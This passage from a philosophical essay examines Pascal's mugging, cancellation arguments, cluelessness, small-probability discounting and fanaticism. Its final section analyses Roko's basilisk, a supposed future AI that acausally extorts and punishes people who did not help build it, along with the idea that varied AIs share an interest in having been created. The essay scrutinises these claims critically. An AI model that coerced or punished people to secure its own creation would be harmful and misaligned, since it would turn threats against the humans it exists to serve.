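| 1.000001 | 5 × 10^−27 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.999999 | −5 × 10^−27 | −5,000 |

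Nobody could detect a difference of one part in a million between L and 1, but with these stakes it is worth 5,000 lives, while five dollars given to a good charity saves a thousandth of a life. Doubting the mugger more doesn't make the two possibilities cancel either, because even if q were a billion times smaller, an L of 2 would still make paying worth 3.3 lives. For the threat to be negligible whatever number he names, q would have to shrink as that number grows, as it does under a leverage penalty.

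Readers disagreed about whether L is really above 1. Everything we know about promises comes from humans, and one reader noted that the mugger claims not to be human. If his claim is true, facts about people may not apply to him, and if it is false, he is already lying for profit. Another reader answered that anything capable of making demands is a person in a broad sense, so such a being should have a weaker tendency to keep its word, but still some. Readers also disagreed about the incentive to lie. A being who really could kill multitudes might do better to exaggerate and ask for ten dollars, but one who can truthfully threaten 3^^^3 people has little need to exaggerate.

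There are also reasons to put L below 1. For instance, the being might be testing people and punish those who give in to threats. But it would be a strange coincidence if these reasons exactly offset the evidence from the words' ordinary meaning. A threat from an alien being is probably slight evidence that it will do what it says. The evidence is stronger if the victim has met this mugger before and he has always kept his word about smaller things.

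One reader complained that Yudkowsky had made up all the numbers and then assumed that paying could only help. Yudkowsky replied that it would be just as bad if paying were more likely to hurt than help, because a machine that multiplied the difference in probability by 3^^^^3 would go to any lengths to avoid giving the mugger his five dollars.

Yudkowsky doubted that even the QWERTYUIOP case would cancel exactly for a machine that calculates with Solomonoff's weights. A world where typing the letters is punished and a world where not typing them is punished require different programs. Which program is longer may depend on the programming language, so the choice of language could determine whether the machine types the letters. A person can refuse to count that arbitrary choice as a reason.

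### An alley full of muggers

Hiller and Hasan give the fullest defence of cancellation, in a dialogue that continues Bostrom's. Their Pascal first tries to escape by choosing his probabilities carefully. He won't say in advance how likely the mugger is to keep any promise whatever, because the mugger could then name a reward large enough to outweigh the answer. He compares this to a game of naming the highest number, which the second player always wins. So he offers a formula instead. The probability that the mugger can deliver x days of bliss is

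1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

Multiplied by x, this never reaches a millionth of a day, so no promise is worth 10 livres.

The mugger, who hasn't yet said how many days he will promise, then introduces his Boss. If he was going to promise n days, she has arranged for 2^n of his colleagues to promise silently the same. Pascal had guessed that the chance of a promise of n days was 1/2^n, which the 2^n colleagues exactly offset, so his expected gain becomes

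(1 / 10^6) × (1/1,001 + 2/1,002 + 3/1,003 + …)

The terms in the brackets approach 1, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal thinks the story about the Boss has one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but dividing an infinite sum by 10^18 leaves it infinite. He can make the sum finite by letting his probabilities fall exponentially. The mugger then asks what reason Pascal has for the new formula, apart from wanting to keep his wallet.

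Pascal admits that he has run out of replies:

| What Pascal does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sets a lowest probability, above zero, for any promise | The mugger promises enough to outweigh it |
| Lets the probability fall as fast as the reward grows | The mugger adds colleagues until the sum is infinite |
| Lets it fall exponentially faster, and changes the formula whenever he hears something new | He has no independent reason for the formula |
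| Refuses to give probabilities | He has no reason to refuse here that wouldn't apply elsewhere |

Hiller and Hasan think this makes the mugging a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg paradox, which concerns a coin game whose prize doubles with every head before the first tail. The expected prize is infinite, though most players win very little. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game by arguing that anyone who offers it is lying about the size of their bank. The mugger doesn't need to show anyone a bank or a coin. He doesn't even need to be present, since anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is secretly a mugger who would reward them for handing over their wallet.

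A stranger then steps out of the shadows and asks what might happen if Pascal refuses. One of the colleagues might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has been insisting that possible events deserve a probability above zero. He can't list all the wonderful things that might follow a refusal or show that they are less likely than what he promises.

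On this account, the mugger tricks Pascal into counting one set of remote rewards while leaving out the equally remote rewards for refusing. These are easy to invent. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* calls this the "naming game", because one can almost always name another claim with high stakes and a low probability.

The stranger tells Pascal that stories that break the laws of nature are not all equally improbable, since a story that combines two independent miracles is less probable than either miracle alone. Remote outcomes still cancel out if each remote outcome of paying has a partner among the remote outcomes of refusing, with the same probability and value, even if the two are different events. For example, the wallet is more likely to grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink if Pascal pays than if he keeps it. But if he keeps it, it is as likely to fly into his own sink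 as it would be to fly into the mugger's if he paid.

Pascal can therefore ignore a newly salient reward only if a symmetrical reward, previously overlooked, might follow from the other choice. If the mugger describes a series of rewards, each one needs a match from the other choice. A tiny probability is not enough reason to ignore an outcome. For example, Pascal won't ignore the slight risk that the emissions from one car journey will make the world worse, because the journey is more likely to make the world worse than better.

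The mugger objects that any large risk can be divided into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out in 10 seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on, and each of these events is extremely improbable. If Pascal may ignore each of them, he has no reason to back away. The stranger answers that backing away makes every one of them less likely, so none is cancelled out by an opposite possibility. This is a good answer, and it gives the symmetry argument an advantage over any rule that simply ignores small probabilities.

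In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek describes a case where opposite possibilities don't cancel out. A warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. For some pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but paying doesn't make it less likely, and there is no comparable reason to think that snow would make her release the medicine to someone who had refused. Kaczmarek would pay the warlord but walk away from a man who offers to save a quadrillion people by magic. Symmetry explains the first choice well, but it explains the second only if an equal and opposite possibility offsets the magician's offer.

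### Does the match hold?

The stranger says that if the two sets of remote outcomes were not equal in total, perhaps Pascal should accept the offer. So everything depends on the match, and here the argument seems weakest. The colleagues who might reward Pascal for refusing might also reward him for paying. Write m for the probability that the mugger himself rewards a choice and b for the probability that somebody else in the alley does, and assume that all the rewards are the same size. Then

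d = (m for paying − m for refusing) + (b for paying − b for refusing)

If nobody has said anything about the other people in the alley, the two b terms are equal and cancel. That leaves the two m terms, and the mugger has said something about those. Adding any number of silent muggers adds equally to both sides.

Hiller and Hasan could reply that Pascal distrusts this mugger too much to give his promise any weight. But their argument from Bayes's rule, that a being with such powers wouldn't bother with a wallet, makes both m terms smaller but not equal. A better reply is that the b terms may differ. A benevolent onlooker would presumably disapprove of swindlers and might prefer to reward people who turn them down. This is a sensible reason to favour refusing, but it no longer appeals to symmetry, and Pascal has to weigh it against the reason to pay.

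Hiller and Hasan are more cautious about plausible claims that small everyday acts could affect the very long future, such as those the mugger makes in Balfour's pub. They say their argument answers such claims only if the tiny risks to future people are symmetrical, and they believe at least some are.

### Equal ignorance

Someone who has no idea which of two outcomes is more probable is not necessarily entitled to treat them as equally probable. According to the *principle of indifference*, a person whose evidence favours none of several mutually exclusive possibilities should give them all the same probability. For example, if she knows only that someone is about to toss a coin, she should give heads and tails a probability of one half each.

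The principle has a well-known flaw, called the problem of multiple partitions. The probabilities it gives depend on how we list the possibilities, even when our ignorance is the same. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of someone about to take a book from a shelf, when all we know is that each cover has a single colour. The probability that the book is red is one half if we list the possibilities as "red" and "not red", but one fifth if we list five colours.

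The same problem arises with an imagined agent. Suppose all we know about a powerful being is that it responds to candles. If we divide the possibilities into "wants them lit" and "wants them unlit", each gets probability 1/2, and the bracket in the formula for d is zero. But someone could instead list four motives: the being wants candles lit because it is lonely, cold or homesick, or wants them unlit because it hates smoke. If we give these four motives equal probability, "lit" gets 3/4 and "unlit" gets 1/4, so the bracket is 1/2, and with large enough stakes we should light candles. Someone who imagines more motives on one side can therefore produce a reason to act without any evidence.

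Many philosophers have concluded that the principle is false. James Lenman used this to argue that we have no idea whether our acts do good or harm overall, a condition philosophers call *cluelessness*. Greaves's example is helping an old lady across the road. Helping her changes when both people reach each later point on their way home, which delays or hurries others, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which child they conceive, and everything that child does is partly a consequence of the help. These effects are likely to be much larger than the benefit to the old lady.

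Greaves argues that the remote effects of helping an old lady cancel out in expectation, although they won't in reality. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but walking past is equally likely to do so, by an equally plausible story. Because the probabilities in each such pair are equal, the remote effects contribute precisely zero to the decision. The actual effects add up more like a random walk. If a walker takes 10,000 steps of equal length, each forwards or backwards at random, the average distance from the starting point at the end is about 80 steps, and it keeps growing with the square root of the number of steps. So helping her will probably turn out much better or much worse than not helping her.

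This reasoning requires some principle of indifference, as Lenman said, and Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state one that works in every case. But rejecting all such principles would be worse, because we could not then criticise someone who was 90 per cent sure, for no reason, that helping the old lady would have one particular remote effect and walking past would have another. Medical research also needs such starting assumptions to get from trial results to the probability that a treatment works. Greaves therefore relies on intuition to identify the cases where indifference is justified, in which every story has an exact counterpart.

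The QWERTYUIOP story is a good example of symmetry because you can swap typing and not typing without changing anything else in it. The swap is harder when the agent has a motive, because a lonely being who wants candles *unlit* makes less sense than one who wants them lit. A convincing motive can therefore break the symmetry, although by the conjunction rule adding it also makes the story less probable.

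### When both sides have reasons

Greaves calls the old lady's case *simple cluelessness* and contrasts it with *complex cluelessness*. In complex cases we have some reason to think the remote effects of one act would tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

The example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly by estimating how many deaths of children under five it prevents. But saving a child also adds a person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and that person may have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents choose to have. People seriously disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. The evaluators also leave out political effects. If outsiders pay for health services,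 local governments may provide less, and citizens may demand less from their governments.

No sensible principle of indifference applies here. The arguments that the world is overpopulated are not symmetric with the arguments that it is underpopulated, and inconclusive evidence for and against a claim doesn't make its probability one half. Greaves suggests that a person in this position might have an imprecise credence.

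The distinction matters in practice when one option has a small known advantage, such as five dollars. That advantage is enough to decide the matter if remote effects contribute exactly zero, but not if they may be enormous in either direction and we can't say which. Greaves notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make such choices without much anguish.

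Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. There are systematic reasons even in the old lady's case, since passers-by who see the help may become more helpful, or the traffic it holds up may include an ambulance. This makes the boundary between the two kinds of cluelessness less sharp, but it affects the QWERTYUIOP case very little. To move that case across the boundary, someone would need an actual reason to connect the letters with what happens in an outer world. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that a simulation's operator might have put the idea into our heads, but the operator could have meant it as a warning or as a lure, so this doesn't tell us whether to type the letters.

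The simulation operator with secret rules about keyboards therefore falls under simple cluelessness, as does a candle-loving being we know nothing else about. We can ignore both, however large the stakes, because neither gives us any reason to prefer one choice over another. If Duncan is right about Pascal's God and the sceptic-favouring god, they fall under complex cluelessness, because scripture supports one side of his inequality and morality supports the other.

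The mugger's case isn't one of simple cluelessness, because he has said what he will do. If a person thinks he is even slightly more likely to keep his word than to do the opposite, and sees nothing on the other side, her d is positive and she isn't clueless. If she also suspects that he or some onlooker punishes people who give in, her cluelessness is complex. In both cases, she can't refuse on the ground that the possibilities cancel. She needs another reason, such as a probability that falls as his threat grows or a limit on how much the threat counts.

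The possibility of a vengeful future machine or a kind simulator should change a decision only if someone can give a reason to expect its supposed policy that doesn't equally support the opposite policy.

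## May very small probabilities be ignored?

A person who can't show that the mugger's threat cancels out might still refuse simply because the chance that he is telling the truth is too small to bother with. *Small-probability discounting* is the rule of treating probabilities below some level as zero when making decisions. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714, and the French naturalist Buffon defended it in 1777. The philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have revived it.

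Smith starts from the fact that everyone ignores outcomes with a probability of zero. People have limited time and can't measure probabilities with perfect precision, so a practical rule must allow some margin of error. If they may ignore zero, they may ignore any probability within that margin. Wilkinson replies in *In defence of fanaticism* that the new rule needs a margin too. People who may ignore probabilities below ε may then ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities. The version of the rule that Smith seems to prefer also wouldn't help against a mugger. In any gamble with finitely many outcomes, it sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome, so it excludes nothing. It matters only for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St. Petersburg game.

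Monton defends ignoring very small probabilities on the grounds that life is short. A common defence of maximising expected utility is that if someone takes a gamble often enough, the average gain will almost certainly be close to the expected gain. But nobody lives long enough to take a one-in-10^16 gamble that often. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life but less convincing for moral choices, because so many people make those that some of their long shots will succeed. That reply assumes that the gambles succeed or fail independently, which muggings don't, because if nobody has magical powers, every payment to every mugger achieves nothing.

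### Where to draw the line

The mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue points out that anyone can divide a large risk into tiny ones, so whether a risk falls below a threshold depends on how someone describes it. Suppose a city has a 1 in 100 chance per century of a catastrophic flood, spread evenly over time. The chance in any given minute is then about 1 in 5.2 billion. A council that ignores probabilities below one in a billion will prepare for the flood if it plans by the century but ignore it if it plans by the minute, although the danger is the same.

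Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, apply the same division to benefits. An even chance of ten happy years can be divided into the countless ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability. Someone who counts each way as a separate outcome and ignores tiny probabilities would treat the whole chance as worthless.

Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that people who ignore very small probabilities will take enormous risks for trivial rewards, as Kaczmarek recounts. For example, someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would accept a one in two million chance of killing a thousand people in return for a penny. If ten million people each did so, we should expect about five of these disasters.

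Kosonen adds in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that alternatives to fanaticism such as discounting are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave a person worse off for certain. In an example with invented numbers, a woman ignores any chance below one in a million. She holds a ticket that is worthless if a coin lands tails but has a 1 in 700,000 chance of saving 10 million lives if it lands heads. Before the toss, the overall chance is 1 in 1.4 million, so she ignores it and pays a dollar to swap the ticket for one that saves a single life on heads. If the coin lands heads, the old ticket's chance rises above her threshold. That ticket is now worth about 14 lives in expectation, so she pays another dollar to get it back. She loses one dollar on tails or two on heads, and gains nothing either way. If she foresees the second trade, she won't make the first, but she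 would then pay someone to make the second trade impossible.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, which ignores the tails of a gamble instead of single outcomes. It sets aside the best outcomes, up to a total probability of perhaps 0.01 per cent, and the worst outcomes up to the same total, and uses them only to break ties. Describing the outcomes more finely then makes no difference, but anyone who plans minute by minute will still ignore the flood.

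### Fifty thousand trades

Discounters want to avoid *fanaticism*, the thesis that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure modest good if the stakes are large enough. Beckstead and Thomas reach this absurd-sounding conclusion by small steps that are hard to reject.

A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999 and otherwise nothing. She accepts. He then offers 100 years at a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and so on. After *n* trades she has

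10^n years with probability 0.999^n

| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

She makes all 50,000 trades with the devil within an hour and dies that night. Each trade looked excellent because it multiplied the prize by ten and lowered its probability by only a thousandth, but together they left her with almost no chance of the prize in exchange for a certain year of life.

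There are only three ways to respond. One can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). One can say that she should have refused some trade however large a prize the devil offered, which they call timidity. Or one can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

It seems natural to refuse a trade at some point, because she could have stopped after ten with a 99 per cent chance of ten billion years. But timidity is also hard to defend. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person thinks that no number of lives could make up for cutting this chance to 9.9 per cent. A redesigned prize saves 10,000 lives but has a 1 per cent chance of failing, in which case it still saves 999. That is surely an improvement. The next design saves 100,000 lives,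 or 998 if it fails, and each later one multiplies the main prize by ten but saves one fewer life if it fails. After 1,000 redesigns, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every redesign was an improvement, the timid person was wrong. Someone whose utility has a ceiling would have to reject one of the redesigns, at a point where saving ten times as many lives adds almost no utility.

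But fanaticism alone doesn't commit anyone to paying Yudkowsky's mugger. It concerns gambles whose probabilities are fixed, as in the story, where the woman knows that the devil's tickets work as described. The mugger only promises a prize, and the probability that he will deliver it may fall as the prize grows.

### Bednets or positronium

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. In his main example, Dyson's wager, a donor has $2,000 to give. One charity distributes bednets and will certainly save one life with the money. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers might support infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson would call the research the better option even if the chance of the donation bringing this about were as low as 1 in 10^100. He thinks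 a large enough finite number of lives would justify it too.

Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive, but distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Barrett answers in *In Defence of Moderation* that the conviction against fanaticism grows stronger on reflection. The experiments also seem too weak to support Wilkinson's view. They show that people neglect risks of 1 per cent, which they should count, but they don't show that people should count a chance of 1 in 10^100.

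One of Wilkinson's more formal arguments concerns scale. He holds that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when all the prizes are multiplied by the same number. Suppose someone thinks that no prize at odds of one in a trillion is better than saving a life for certain, but that some prize at those odds is better than curing a headache for certain. If curing some number of headaches is as good as saving a life, then multiplying both prizes in the second comparison by that number changes her ranking, because the long shot is no longer better. She could avoid this by saying that no prize at those odds is better than even the slightest certain benefit. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

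### Stochastic dominance and ancient Egypt

Wilkinson's other arguments rely on *stochastic dominance*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, an even chance of saving one life or three dominates an even chance of saving one life or two. Almost all decision theorists agree that we should prefer the dominant gamble.

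A long shot doesn't dominate a sure thing on its own, because the sure thing is more likely to do at least a little good. But it can do so once we add *background uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about good and bad things that the choice won't affect. Kosonen gives a simple construction, which works with the following invented numbers. A donor can either create one happy life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of creating 11. There is a distant planet that she can't affect. It has a 10 per cent chance of being empty, and a 9 per cent chance each of having 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 happy inhabitants. The long shot succeeds exactly when the planet is empty. The totals for both places are then:

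| Total happy lives | Chance with the sure thing | Chance with the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The long shot dominates because its only effect is to move 1 per cent of probability from the worst total to the best. The same construction works for much smaller chances. If the planet might have any number of inhabitants up to a million, a one-in-a-million chance of creating 1,000,001 lives can dominate creating one life for certain.

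It seems obvious that the donor should ignore the planet, since nothing she does affects it. If she may ignore it, the long shot must have been better all along, and because the same argument works for any probability, fanaticism follows. If she rejects fanaticism and keeps stochastic dominance, her choice of charity has to depend on what she doesn't know about a distant planet. In Wilkinson's own example, which uses ancient Egypt instead, a person who rejects fanaticism may find that the better charity depends on her uncertainty about how well life went there. His version makes the long shot's success independent of how well life went in Egypt, but her uncertainty must be very wide, with extreme possibilities becoming less likely only slowly.

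Wilkinson adds a stranger case, in which the donor prefers the long shot because she is uncertain about what happened in the ancient Indus Valley. She could find out through years of research, but she already knows that any answer would lead her to consider the long shot no better than the sure thing. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational to hold a preference that one would abandon after learning the facts, whatever they turned out to be.

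Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found a flaw in this reasoning. The rule that we may ignore whatever we can't affect, which Russell calls separability, conflicts with stochastic dominance itself. Let W be a version of the St. Petersburg game that creates 2 lives if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Let X and Y be lotteries with the same probabilities but one life fewer each time: 1, 3, 7 and so on. W dominates both of them. By separability, running W here and W again in a distant galaxy must therefore be better than running X here and Y there. But with one extra coin, X and Y can be arranged like this:

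| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2W − 1 |
| Y | 2W − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2W | 2W |

Each lottery still has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. But together the lotteries always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so they can't be worse.

The argument for fanaticism works again if separability is limited to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. But our reason for ignoring the distant planet was that we can't affect it, and that reason applies however many outcomes a lottery has. Russell shows that the principle behind the Indus Valley argument, unless restricted, also conflicts with fanaticism. He finds neither argument persuasive, but he doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks every consistent view is very strange.

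### A permissive middle position

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, rejects both fanaticism and its most general denial. Against fanaticism, Tarsney argues that a fanatic can always construct a lottery like W that she prefers to every one of its possible results. This exposes her to a money pump, and Kosonen gives a simple version. The fanatic holds a ticket for a lottery that is slightly better than W because it creates one more life in each case. Once she learns its result, whatever that is, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh ticket for W. She foresees this and pays $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, so she has paid to keep something she could have kept for nothing. Tarsney admits that a fanatic might accept such losses as an unfortunate feature of infinite lotteries, but counts them heavily against her view.

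The argument against the opposite extreme begins with the observation that people rarely choose between a certainty and a tiny chance. A voter's candidate may already have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one vote raises it very slightly. Anyone who objects to fanaticism should presumably also object to giving such small *differences* unlimited weight. To deny fanaticism in general is therefore to hold that, whatever is at stake, some sure improvement is always better than a small enough change in probability.

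Tarsney (2023) had already argued in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that that view leads to circular preferences. Suppose someone always prefers one extra happy life for certain to any change in an outcome that has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Imagine a draw with 1,000 equally likely tickets. She will agree to add one life whichever ticket is drawn, in exchange for 1,000 fewer lives if it is ticket 1. She will then make the same deal for ticket 2, and so on through ticket 1,000. After all the deals, the outcome for each ticket has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,000, so she is back where she began, although she considered every deal an improvement.

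Ignoring the tails avoids this circle only because it still allows many fanatical choices. If the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent, lowering it by a thousandth of a percentage point changes the middle of the distribution, not the tails, so the change counts in full.

Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes between the extremes. A person may have a utility function with a ceiling, or may leave her preferences about some extreme gambles unsettled. She may also care about the chance that things turn out well enough, not just the average outcome. In one of Tarsney's examples, a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two escape ships. Each works only if a different physical theory is true, and the theories are equally likely. The first theory implies that the universe contains millions of other civilisations, and the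 second that we are almost certainly alone. The choice makes no difference to any individual's prospects, but it seems reasonable to build the ship that works if we are alone, because life will then very probably survive somewhere whichever theory is true.

Background uncertainty limits this freedom. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proved that a gamble with a higher expected value comes to dominate its rival once there is enough background uncertainty, but that, for any fixed amount of it, this fails if the advantage depends on small enough probabilities. For a long shot with an astronomical prize, the later book gives an approximate threshold. The long shot dominates if its probability is greater than

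x / R

where x is the value of the sure benefit that one gives up and R is the spread of the background uncertainty, measured as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally and adds up, and that extreme totals become improbable only slowly. We know so little about how many people and animals have lived, and how well, that Tarsney puts R at billions of human lives at least.

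Suppose R is a trillion lives. If five dollars could otherwise save a thousandth of a life, the threshold for paying a mugger is 10^−3 / 10^12, or 10^−15. In the earlier example where a threat was twice as likely to come from a being who punishes refusal, the net probability difference, d, was 3.3 × 10^−21, far below this threshold. Stochastic dominance therefore doesn't require the victim to pay, however many lives the mugger names. But the threshold falls with the price. A two-dollar candle has a threshold of 4 × 10^−16, and d in the candle example was 2 × 10^−13. With 10^20 lives at stake, stochastic dominance would require lighting the candle if we could trust that value of d, so someone facing a very cheap demand still has to ask whether d is really positive.

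Tarsney thinks donations to reduce the risk of human extinction probably pass the test, even when each donation reduces it only by a tiny amount. Wearing full protective equipment to work every day, in case you carry an unknown pathogen that could end humanity, probably doesn't pass.

### Unlikely weather and magic

Kaczmarek instead distinguishes between kinds of possibility. The warlord who will release medicine if it snows in Los Angeles and the stranger who will save a quadrillion people by magic may offer the same expected value. But snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of how the world works, while magic would force us to abandon it.

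Kaczmarek's first version of the test lets a person ignore any possibility that would require large enough changes to her picture of the world. Ten heads in a row is improbable but requires no changes. The test fails when she is unsure which picture is correct. Suppose a device in her garage will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and she thinks the two equally likely. Under the rival theory, the disaster would require very large changes. Averaged over both theories, the changes are still fairly large, so the test might let her ignore the disaster and switch the device on.

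Under the revised test, an outcome is outlandish only if she gives a tiny total probability to all the models of the world in which it occurs. She may ignore such an outcome but doesn't have to. The garage device is not outlandish by this test, because she gives string theory a probability of one half. The flood isn't either, however finely she divides the century, because its chance in any given minute comes from a model she fully accepts. This is an advantage over a plain threshold.

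Martin Smith has independently proposed a similar test, based on what would be normal. According to Kaczmarek, Smith would probably allow people to ignore the snow as well, and so to turn down the warlord. Both tests are meant to capture what makes a possibility far-fetched, but they evidently classify very unusual weather differently.

Neither test stops every mugger. Kaczmarek expects that anyone who keeps raising the stakes will eventually have to claim something that contradicts our basic understanding of the world. That seems right for 3^^^^3 lives, but Bostrom has estimated that civilisation could one day support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives, which would require no magic. The stranger who asked for a pint because of humanity's long future could therefore pass Kaczmarek's test. The revised test also depends on what a person already believes. A devout woman thinks it highly probable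 that there is a God who judges people, so divine punishment isn't outlandish to her. An atheist may ignore the same punishment, but only because she already considered it extremely improbable.

The tests also miss the error of privileging a hypothesis, because a merely possible agent can be ordinary. A secretive billionaire might pay for a million vaccinations if a certain woman wears a green hat tomorrow. Rich people with odd whims exist, so she can't dismiss him as outlandish. But she has no reason to wear the hat, because nothing suggests that he would reward a green hat rather than a bare head. Mortimer Snodgrass is even more ordinary, so neither test would stop the police from investigating him.

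## Should the idea of a punishing future AI change what people do?

In July 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not done all they could to bring it about. Because hearing the argument supposedly puts a person in danger, readers came to call it *Roko's basilisk*, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

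The AI in the story is meant to be good. Yudkowsky had written about an AI that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people want, with room for moral progress. Roko reasoned that such an AI would want people to create it as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more.

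A machine that doesn't exist yet can't send anyone a threat, so its influence would have to be *acausal*. Acausal influence or bargaining takes place between agents who cannot communicate and only reason about each other's decisions. A threat made this way is called acausal extortion.

Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains the mechanism with two agents, Alice, who exists now, and Bob, who will exist later. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has read his program, so if she is certain that he will exist, she has a reason to leave the money even though nobody has asked her to.

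Alice's reasoning is ordinary. Her choice comes first and causes Bob's response, so even a causal decision theorist would pay. Only Bob needs an unusual decision theory, because by the time he can punish Alice, she has either left the money or not. If Bob were a causal decision theorist, he wouldn't bother to punish her, and Alice would see that in his program. But under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, and the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai developed after it, an agent should consider correlations that its choice doesn't cause. A Bob who follows one of these theories might reason that Alice has, in effect, a copy of his program in her head, so she will have foreseen whatever he decides about punishing her.

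### The post and the legend

Roko concluded in the post that nobody should build an AI that reasons like this, and was not trying to raise money. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates, Roko sided with the mob. Most other commenters rejected Roko's argument.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and the discussion, and banned the subject from the site for several years. The ban gave the argument far more publicity than it would otherwise have had. LessWrong's users couldn't explain what they thought of it, so for years the main account was on another website, RationalWiki. Its editors inferred that the users believed the argument, and they thought Roko had meant to promote Yudkowsky's AI project. In 2014 *Slate* called the argument "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". According to the Alignment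 Forum article, the reports that LessWrong's users took the basilisk seriously cited no evidence except the site's moderation.

The misunderstanding is forgivable, because Yudkowsky angrily commented in 2010 that Roko had potentially given superintelligent machines more motive to do extremely evil things. In 2014 he explained that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right. He had feared that some unknown variant might be, and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. The two statements are compatible, since he already doubted in 2010 that anyone knew enough about such a machine to be at risk. However, the 2014 explanation is a recollection, and Yudkowsky had a reputation to defend. In any case, a moderator's reasons for deleting a post are almost no evidence of how future machines will behave.

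### Which premises have evidence?

The threat of punishment by a future AI gives a person a reason to act only if somebody builds such an AI, it can identify or recreate her, it gains by carrying out the punishment, and she can predict its behavior well enough for the threat to be credible.

There is good evidence that people may build very powerful AI, which makes the basilisk a more serious possibility than a mugger with magic powers. One worried writer relies heavily on this difference in a long LessWrong essay from April 2026, arguing that the AI would come from our own planet, perhaps within decades, and that we have some idea of what it would want. But this is evidence for powerful AI of any kind. The claim that it would punish people for not having helped is an added detail that needs separate support.

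The AI could easily identify a person who was still alive and had written about the subject online. If she had died, it would have to recreate her from records, and someone who replied to the worried writer doubted that enough information about her brain would survive. The writer answered that the copy needn't be exact, because the AI could simulate roughly average people who had had the same thoughts. That would make the punishment easier to carry out but weaker as a threat, because she has less reason to fear a copy's fate as her own when it resembles her less.

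The other two premises have hardly any evidence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. We also can't assume that a future AI would use the kind of decision theory Bob needs. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that an acausal theory may maximise expected utility by its own measure without helping the agents who use it acquire more resources, so competition between machines need not favour it.

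### Would other machines punish the opposite?

The many-gods objection also applies to AIs. If one possible AI would punish people who failed to help it, another might punish people who helped its rival.

The worried writer reasonably replies that these possibilities need not balance. As another forum user pointed out, developers don't pick an AI at random from all possible minds. An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it exists, so machines with very different goals might share an interest in having been built. An AI that wanted to cover the universe with spherical water planets would probably have no equally likely counterpart that wanted the opposite. The writer therefore expects more of the possible punishers to favor those who helped.

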